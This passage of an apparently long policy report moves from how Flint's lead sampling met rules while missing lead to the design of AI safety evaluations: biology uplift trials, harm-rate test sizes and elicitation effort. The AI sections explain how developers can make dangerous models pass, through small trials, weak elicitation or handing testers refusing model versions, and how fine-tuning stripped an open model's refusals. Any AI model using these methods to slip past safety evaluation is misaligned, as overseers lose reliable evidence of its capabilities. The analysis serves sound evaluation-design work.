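According to the same brief, the city went back to only 14 of the 100 homes from the previous round, and all 14 had tested below 15 ppb. Edwards called this cherry-picking. The address lists clearly show that the city failed to return to most of the same homes, but the low readings are weaker evidence of intent. The 90th percentile in the first round was 6 ppb, so at most ten of the 100 homes could have been above 15 ppb, and 14 homes picked at random would have missed all of them at least 20% of the time.

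The ACLU found a more suspicious pattern among samples from the last days of June. Seven came from one stretch of Flushing Road, where the city had replaced the water main in 2007, and none was above 6 ppb. Utilities often replace lead service lines when they replace the main. But a city worker who lived nearby had approached some of the residents, so convenience could also explain the cluster.

### The way residents drew the water

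The city told residents to run the cold tap for at least five minutes before leaving the water to stand for six hours. This "pre-flushing" clears out water that has been sitting in the lead service line. The city also supplied narrow-necked bottles, which people could fill only from a gently running tap, and a slow flow dislodges less lead. Davis and colleagues thought these practices might be permissible but were not designed to detect risks to public health.

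An EPA scientist had warned about pre-flushing in February 2015. In July, MDEQ said it would not change its instructions until new state regulations came out. The size of the effect in Flint is uncertain. Edwards's team compared the two methods in 20 homes that the city had already tested and found significantly lower lead with the city's method. An earlier study in Chicago found lower readings at most sites after pre-flushing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison homes in that study used water normally before the test, including for showers and dishwashing, which also flush the pipes.

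The Virginia Tech team and local residents gave out 300 kits without the pre-flushing instruction and got 271 samples back. Of these, 45 (almost 17%) were above 15 ppb, and the 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb. If 17% of all homes in the city were above 15 ppb, a random sample of 71 would include eight or fewer of them about 15% of the time, so the city's original figure of 11.3% does not prove manipulation by itself. But the city was supposed to sample worst-case homes, and Virginia Tech's volunteers were not a worst-case sample, so the city should have found more lead than Virginia Tech did.

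### What an inspector could have checked

| Act | Rule affected | How to check it | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting 60 homes instead of 100 | Number | Sample count and population estimate | Defensible; the late timing is questionable |
| Certifying homes as having lead lines without records | Coverage | Ask for the records, then inspect the pipes | City lacked the records; intent unproven |
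| Testing mostly new homes | Coverage | Compare the two address lists | Clear from the lists; deliberate avoidance of high readings unproven |
| Pre-flushing and narrow bottles | Procedure | Read the instructions, then retest without them | Undisputed, but not expressly banned |
| Removing two high readings | Cutoff | Compare the draft and final reports | Removal undisputed; grounds and motive disputed |

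The number of homes is the easiest minimum to verify, and Flint met it, with 69 samples against a requirement of 60. An inspector could also have spotted the changed addresses, missing readings and pre-flushing instructions by checking the paperwork, provided the city handed over its drafts and earlier lists. But an inspector could not tell from a certificate whether a home really had a lead line, or from a laboratory result whether the tap had been pre-flushed.

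Even good records can be wrong. Michigan DEQ's file for the first half of 2018 includes a home where a visit found lead although the city's records listed copper. By then the department was counting only validated high-risk homes, of which it had 220.

Checking records also requires an inspector who wants to find problems. In Flint, the state regulator received the original 71 results and had two removed, so the effective check came from residents, outside scientists and EPA staff.

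### The revised rules

EPA revised the rule in 2021 and again in 2024. The changes had little to do with the required number of homes. *Tap Sampling Guidance for LCRR Compliance*, by the engineering consultancy CDM Smith, notes that the 2021 version kept the old numbers but required all samples to come from homes with lead service lines where these are available. EPA (2024) ranks sampling sites in five tiers and places homes whose only known risk is copper pipe with lead solder in the fourth. Such homes could once make up half the sample.

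The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2026) also requires water systems to choose homes based on an inventory of service lines. An inspector can compare the sample list with this inventory, though the inventory itself still needs to be checked against the pipes in the ground. If a system has enough homes with lead lines, it calculates the 90th percentile from those sites alone, so it can no longer offset high readings with those from safer homes.

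The new rules ban pre-flushing and require wide-mouthed bottles. Under the 2024 version, testers at homes with lead service lines take both the first and the fifth litre from the tap, and the higher reading counts. The fifth litre is included because it is more likely to have stood in the service line. The cutoff falls from 15 to 10 ppb.

Most of this was not yet binding in 2026, because the 2024 rule gives water systems until November 2027 to comply. Utilities have challenged it, and a federal court heard the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026). In August, EPA had finalized guidance on finding and replacing lead pipes, over environmental groups' objections (Willson, *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections*, 2026).

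Michigan moved faster, lowering its own cutoff to 12 ppb in 2025. Flint's 90th percentile for the second half of that year was 6 ppb, based on 61 sites with known lead lines. Sixteen of those sites were businesses or multi-family buildings, and the Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy said the figure had risen by 3 ppb partly because more business sites were sampled. Ten years earlier, the department's predecessor had excluded a high reading because it came from a business.

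It is too early to tell whether the federal changes will raise detected lead levels nationwide. The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from New York City's schools, which used to run the taps for two hours the night before testing. With that flushing, about 1% of outlets had lead levels above 15 ppb. The city then repeated the tests without flushing, and the results for one third of the schools showed a ninefold increase in the number of outlets above 15 ppb.

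Some evidence also suggests that scrutiny changed what water systems report. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes an analysis of reports from 2011 to 2020. Before Flint became a national scandal, about 3% of medium-sized systems and 0.5% of small ones reported a figure rounded exactly to a federal threshold, more than the researchers would expect by chance. Afterwards, this excess almost disappeared. This suggests that systems manipulated reported figures less, but it doesn't show that they began testing riskier homes or finding more lead.

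## Biology uplift trials: what "no significant difference" can show about an AI model

AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. AI models now beat specialists on many written biology tests, but a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same harmless stand-in tasks, and let only one group use the AI model. Both groups can search the internet, so the trial measures what the model adds to ordinary tools.

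The usual measure is the uplift ratio, which is the AI group's success rate or average score divided by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The developer is testing for a hazard, so it compares the ratio with a level of concern, such as 2.8 or 5. A small trial will probably find "no significant difference" even if the model helps.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The control group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that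 normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone, without instructions and with harmless materials, on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
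|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

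None of these differences is statistically significant, but other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model pooling all five tasks gave an estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio was above 1. They added the pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks.

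### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

If a model had doubled the completion rate from the observed 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had only about a 29% chance of producing a significant result under the exact test it used. The usual approximation gives 39%. The paper's own estimate is 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect. The trial would have missed a doubling about two times in three, though it had about a 99% chance of detecting a fivefold increase.

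The control group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant difference. With 12, the ratio would have been 2.4, with the upper end of its interval at about 6, but the headline would still have been "no significant difference".

The trial's confidence interval includes a doubling of the share of novices who complete the core tasks but excludes a ratio above 2.62. In absolute terms, it excludes an increase of more than 6.9 percentage points.

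The low completion rate was bad luck for Hong and colleagues, who had no model to sell, but a developer could benefit from choosing tasks that almost nobody can finish in the time allowed. Very easy tasks would also help the developer, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate. In the cell culture task, 55% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.8 even if everyone using the model had succeeded.

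A third group with a skilled human tutor could serve as a positive control. If the tutored group did no better than the internet group, the tasks would be too hard, or the time too short, for the trial to show much about the AI model.

### Developers' own trials

Developers have published few uplift trials. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one for its models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) also lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants and a nonsignificant ratio of 1.15, and Meta trials without published scores. Two of the Anthropic trials it lists, with 24 and 30 participants, also have no published scores, only the finding that the difference was not significant. The 24-person trial had eight people per group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of finding a significant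 difference only if the model raises scores by about 1.5 times the standard deviation between participants.

Anthropic gave more detail in its May 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The ratio to the control group's score was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8, and significantly higher at 5 or above.

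Both models were below the published threshold of 2.8, which made no allowance for uncertainty, but Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was too close to it to rule out a dangerous level of help. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, partly because outside experts who questioned the model had also raised concerns. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

No result in this trial could have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score in the AI group would have produced a ratio of 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means the difference between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75. A developer that recruits a more capable control group therefore makes a high ratio harder to reach.

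The measured uplift also depends on the grading. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from its original system card, but the same model's ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated scoring guide. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the released one, which would tend to lower the measured uplift.

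By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped using a ratio as the benchmark in its main biology trial. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a laboratory protocol, and graders counted errors that would make it fail, up to 18. The capability would count as notable if the AI group averaged fewer than 1.8 such errors.

| Group | People | Average critical errors |
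|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | Not stated, but significantly worse than with Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

With an error count, a strong control group can't hide a model's abilities. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical errors, so the result was clearly on the safe side of the benchmark despite the small group. Anthropic applied its safeguards against help with known weapons anyway, so the trial no longer determined whether the model received them.

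A second trial informed Anthropic's judgment about novel weapons. Ten biologists each used Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have considered the capability notable if a single plan had been both workable and substantially better because of the model. No plan met both conditions, but zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. If one in ten such biologists could succeed, a trial with ten people would produce no successes 35% of the time, compared with 4% for a trial with 30. This benchmark therefore gives the developer a reason to recruit as few people as possible.

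Anthropic had something close to a positive control, since experts could consistently write largely feasible scenarios. This shows the task was possible, but not that ten people were enough. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### Three rules applied to the same results

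The table applies three possible rules to six results. A model passes the point cutoff if the measured ratio is below 2.8, the significance rule if the trial finds no significant difference, and the interval cutoff if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 2.8. Anthropic chose 2.8 for written plans, so applying it to laboratory work is only an illustration.

The last row comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial in which novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

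| Result | Ratio (95% interval) | Point cutoff | No significant difference | Interval cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hong and colleagues, virus production | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture, regular attenders only | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 plans | 1.70 (about 0.95–3.0) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
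| Anthropic, Opus 4 plans | 2.53 (about 1.4–4.4) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Computer-based tasks | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The significance rule has the same fault as the FDA's old power approach for generic drugs. It fails the cell culture result, where the help was modest and fairly precisely estimated, but passes virus production, where a threefold increase is still plausible. The cell culture result also depends on which participants are included. The AI group did significantly better among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but the p-value was 0.059 among all 153. A developer under the significance rule would prefer to include everyone, which is also the analysis Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance.

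When so few people succeed, one more success can change whether a result passes the interval cutoff. If one more person in the AI group had completed the core tasks, both groups would have had five completions, and the upper end of the interval would have risen from 2.62 to about 3.1, which would have failed the cutoff.

The intervals for the Anthropic trials are uncertain because the system card doesn't define its plus-or-minus figures. It gives scores of 42% ± 11% for the Sonnet 4 group and 25% ± 13% for the control group. The table treats the plus-or-minus figures as 95% intervals, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' description of the Sonnet 4 result as nonsignificant. If they are standard deviations, the upper end of the interval for Sonnet 4 would be about 2.5 and the model would pass. A regulator using an interval cutoff would have to require developers to report uncertainty in a standard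 way.

Whether a result passes depends on the limit as much as on the rule. The core-task result from Hong and colleagues would fail the interval cutoff if the limit were 2, but only the computer-based result would fail if it were 5.

### The proposal for 95% power

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural research, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They propose that researchers:

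- choose the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift, and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it;
- follow a nonsignificant result with an equivalence test, the kind of test FDA uses for generic drugs, before claiming that the model is safe;
- register the design and analysis before collecting data, through a secure system run by a national AI safety institute.

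The first step is to set a minimum standard for trial design, and its strictness depends almost entirely on the effect size chosen. The table uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and an assumed control-group success rate of 6.6%, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Smallest uplift of concern | People per group for 95% power | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 47 | 28% |
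| Threefold | 141 | 58% |
| Twofold | 443 | 95% |

A developer needs 94 people in total for a trial with 95% power to detect a fivefold effect, compared with 886 to detect a twofold effect with the same power. If the regulator accepted "no significant difference" as a pass, a model that doubles novices' success rate would pass the smaller trial 72% of the time.

The equivalence test removes the incentive to run a small trial. With 47 people per group, the developer of a model that gives no help would have only about a two-thirds chance of showing that uplift is below fivefold. Raising that chance to 95% would take well over 100 people per group. The developer should therefore make the trial large enough to show equivalence, as FDA now recommends to generic drug makers, and not just large enough to detect a difference.

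Equivalence testing can't correct a limit on effect size that is too loose. If the limit is a fivefold increase in success, a model that doubles success is within it, and a large trial will clear that model nearly every time. Whoever sets the limit decides how much extra danger is acceptable as well as how many people the trial needs.

There is no agreed way to pick the threshold. Anthropic's two thresholds were ratios of 2.8 and 5. In a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift. From a starting rate of 6.6%, that would be a ratio of about 3.3. Righetti is a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

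Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tried to connect trial results to real-world risk. They surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median respondent had expected the AI group in the trial by Hong and colleagues to succeed 27% of the time, far above the 5.2% it achieved.

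Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% in the AI group and 5% in the control group. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a fivefold uplift would more than double the risk of such a catastrophe, it is hard to defend as the smallest effect worth detecting. The forecasts are opinions, and the same people had been badly wrong about the trial, but a regulator could use this method to justify a limit openly.

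The ratio also causes a problem when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat the resulting infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and would give the model the highest level of scrutiny. In small trials, this would often be a false alarm. If 5% of people succeed with or without the model, and each group has ten people, there is a 24% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person in the AI group does.

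Preregistration limits the changes a developer can make after seeing the results, but some flexibility is still necessary. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial, then switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They also reduced the output required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had too little material to work with. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, and a regulator could allow such changes on the same condition.

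Even with registration, a developer can run several trials and submit the best one unless the regulator requires it to register them all. A developer can also register a weak design, so the independent review that Vaccaro and colleagues want before data collection matters more than registration.

### Cost, delay and stand-in tasks

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million. Righetti argues that this is comparable to the cost of major biology benchmarks, which are automated tests of the model alone. He puts two of them at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, although developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model. A trial of 886 people would cost about $11 million if every cost grew in proportion, but probably less in practice because, according to Righetti, most costs are fixed. He considers skilled staff the main constraint.

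Delay is a more serious objection. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

Righetti proposes running pooled trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using benchmarks in between. Developers could share the cost, and they would build safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial finds a problem with a model on the company's own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

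Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials. There is little data to fit it to at present, since their review contains only nine numerical ratios, from five studies with different tasks and grading methods. Models have also passed expert level on most of the biology benchmarks, so predictions for new models would often rely on scores near the top of the scale, where benchmarks distinguish poorly between models.

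A larger sample cannot show how well a trial's stand-in tasks represent the real danger. The lower end of the interval in the computer-based trial was 2.63, just above the upper end of 2.62 for the core laboratory tasks. The two trials measured different things, and a developer free to choose between them would choose the laboratory trial, which gave the lower estimate. Anthropic describes its written-plan trials as much weaker stand-ins for real scenarios, since they leave out practical skill and access to materials. But a laboratory trial can understate the danger, because determined attackers might learn to use a model better than the participants did. Hong and colleagues gave participants only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine.

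Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on similar harmless tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. This is sensible, but their suggested standards are modest. In one example they accept a correlation of 0.25, which means uplift on one task explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. Applying the results to a dangerous task still requires judgment, because nobody can ethically run a trial of that task.

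*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers and concludes that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". It recommends measuring success at several points in the task and recording how people use the model, which could help developers design better safeguards.

The step-by-step results from Hong and colleagues support part of this argument, because they showed help that the completion rates alone did not. But a regulator deciding whether to approve a model still needs to know how large an effect the data can rule out. Detailed measurements can make that estimate more precise without adding participants, provided the researchers decide beforehand which measurements will count. Otherwise a developer could record 22 steps and emphasise the ones where its model helped least.

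## Automated tests of AI models: sample size, task coverage and elicitation

A human uplift trial can take more than a year, so developers need faster evidence between finishing a model and releasing it. In an automated test, software gives the model hundreds or thousands of questions or tasks, and a program or a second AI model grades the answers.

Automated tests estimate how often a model produces a harmful output, such as instructions it should have refused to give, and more trials make the estimate more precise. They also test whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, such as breaking into a company's network. That question calls for different evidence, because a thousand failures may only show that the testers used the model badly.

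### How often a model produces a harmful output

The calculation for a product's failure rate also applies to a model's harm rate. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, requiring harmless responses to all 299 test prompts keeps the chance of wrongly clearing it below 5%. For a harm rate of 0.1%, Kaur calculates that the test needs about 3,000 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is long enough for the 1% case, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would complete it without a harmful response 59% of the time.

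Comparing two models takes far more data. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% between an old model and a new one. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A developer that tests both models on those 520 prompts would also miss an increase from 0.5% to 1% more than three-quarters of the time, and would then report "no significant increase".

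A few thousand prompts can be too few if only a fraction of the outputs count toward the result. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied how extreme a model's most toxic outputs become. The measure used only the most toxic 5% of outputs, so a pilot with 2,000 prompts produced 100 useful observations. In that pilot, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to change the measure by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

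Kaur also works out how much a clean record should change a regulator's mind. Let p be a harm rate that is too high and rp an acceptable one, where r is a fraction such as one half. The chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)^n at the high rate and (1 − rp)^n at the acceptable rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which a clean record multiplies the odds that the rate is too high. To bring that factor down to τ, the developer needs roughly

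n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

prompts. If p is 1% and r is one half, 138 clean prompts halve the odds, and 915 cut them to a hundredth. The right τ depends on the cost of a mistake. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two kinds of model are equally likely at the start, τ is 1/100.

The same formula gives the lowest rate that testing can usefully address. If 100,000 trials is the most that anyone can run, and a clean record is informative only if it at least halves the odds, that rate is 0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Outputs that rare can still matter, because a service that answered ten million similar prompts a day would produce about 140 of them.

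This boundary is specific to Kaur's comparison, in which the test must distinguish a rate from half that rate. If 100,000 trials produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is still about 3 in 100,000. A regulator whose limit is above that can use an interval cutoff as usual.

All these figures assume the trials are roughly independent. But test writers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar the answers to prompts from the same template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a regulator required 3,000 prompts, a developer could write 30 templates and have a program paraphrase each one 100 times. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the 3,000 prompts would provide about as much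 information as 275 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but it shows why a regulator setting a minimum should count templates, or require developers to report ρ, instead of just counting prompts.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, a figure that would be closer to what a user experiences.

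A procedure that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than thousands of extra prompts. Suppose an expert team can draw harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed list of prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence. But a high success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a procedure informative. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds less than ninefold.

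These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are difficult to measure. The calculation also counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each based on the previous answer.

### Whether a model can do a dangerous task at all

One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, refused, misread the instructions, lacked a tool or ran out of time. How often each happens depends on elicitation.

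The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the leading developers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists elicitation techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and "scaffolds", which are programs that guide the model through a long task. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

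A measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, unless something has inflated it, such as test answers in the training data. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a capability claim which leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.

More runs of a weak procedure don't raise this lower bound much. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task, but there is only a 50% chance that the testers' prompts and tools are good enough to reveal this ability. If they are, each run succeeds 30% of the time. The model then has about a 51% chance of failing all of ten runs and a 50% chance of failing all of 1,000. The extra 990 runs barely help because a setup that can't reveal the ability fails every time. If better elicitation raises the chance that the setup works from 50% to 90%, the chance of failing all of ten runs falls to about 13%.

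A confidence interval doesn't account for error from weak elicitation, which moves the whole interval down, much as mild laboratory conditions do for a faulty product. A dangerous model can therefore pass an interval cutoff by a wide margin. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state whether each test could show that a model lacks an ability, and what score would show it.

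### How far scores move with effort

Researchers have measured the effect of extra effort by giving the same model a larger computing budget, more attempts, better tools or further training. Computing budgets are usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. The table shows the average gains across the models.

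| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
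| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

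Cybersecurity scores are especially sensitive to the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main set only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. AISI also estimates the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about two hours to 14 hours. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a small fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may be too small to show all that this year's can do.

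Larger token budgets don't always raise a model's success rate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model's success rate on a set of hacking challenges barely changed with a much larger budget.

Allowing several answers raised scores on all five benchmarks in the table, but the gain depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9.3 percentage points when the models received no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This may overstate the danger when the user can't tell which answer is correct. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may be unable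 to identify the correct one.

Attackers can also modify the model or the software around it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, with no outside help, was enough to raise an open model's score on challenges from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40% relative to its starting point. Extra attempts also helped, with diminishing returns. The paper notes that attackers can retry freely on a copy of a program but may get only one chance against a live system that locks them out.

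OpenAI made a much more expensive attempt before it released the weights of its gpt-oss model, which anyone can now download and retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. They trained the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. The retrained model scored higher than human experts.

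The same effort achieved little in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They acknowledge that their training data and tools were limited, so these results may understate what the model can do.

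### What an elicitation minimum could require

Elicitation can raise a score a lot, a little or not at all, and a developer can't know which without trying it. Since the developer usually hopes for a low score, a regulator has reason to set a minimum level of elicitation effort.

Developers' disclosures suggest that such a rule could make a difference. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation, which the EU's code of practice covers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several techniques, although OpenAI didn't say which tests had used some of them. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, though these companies may have done more than they published.

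The simplest minimum requirement for elicitation would be a list of techniques, but a developer could satisfy it with one careless attempt at each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a company only half marks for a safety policy that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, because the policy doesn't show that this effort would match what a likely attacker could do. A regulator could instead set one of three stricter requirements.

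A rule could set a minimum budget of tokens and attempts that the developer must allow for each task. Compliance is easy to check from logs, but any fixed number will quickly become outdated. The usual budget for FrontierMath has already grown from 100,000 tokens to one million. AISI is working on a more flexible version, a "minimum informative budget", which testers find by raising the budget until the model stops solving additional tasks.

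A developer could comply with either version on paper by dividing 50 million tokens into ten attempts of five million, none of them long enough for tasks that need ten million in one run. It could also use poor software around the model, so that the score stops rising early. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from time limits or caps on the number of steps. A budget rule therefore needs to cover the length of each attempt and the software around the model, as well as the total number of tokens.

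As a positive control, the developer would run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability before testing a new model, and report how often the procedure detected the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report this rate, and argues that without it nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a negative result is.

The control also needs an adequate sample size. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure finds the ability at least 90% of the time, a developer needs 29 successes in 29 independent tries. With nine successes in ten tries, the true rate could be as low as about 61%.

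A developer could technically meet this requirement by choosing an easy control, such as a model whose capabilities are so far above the danger threshold that it would succeed under almost any prompt. The developer could also put more effort into eliciting capabilities from the control than from the new model. The regulator would therefore have to choose a control close to the danger threshold and require the developer to use the same elicitation procedure on both models.

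Independent testers gain nothing from a low score, so they have less reason to stop testing early. But a developer could give them only a few days, a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, or no permission to retrain it. The published report would still say that an independent team had found nothing.

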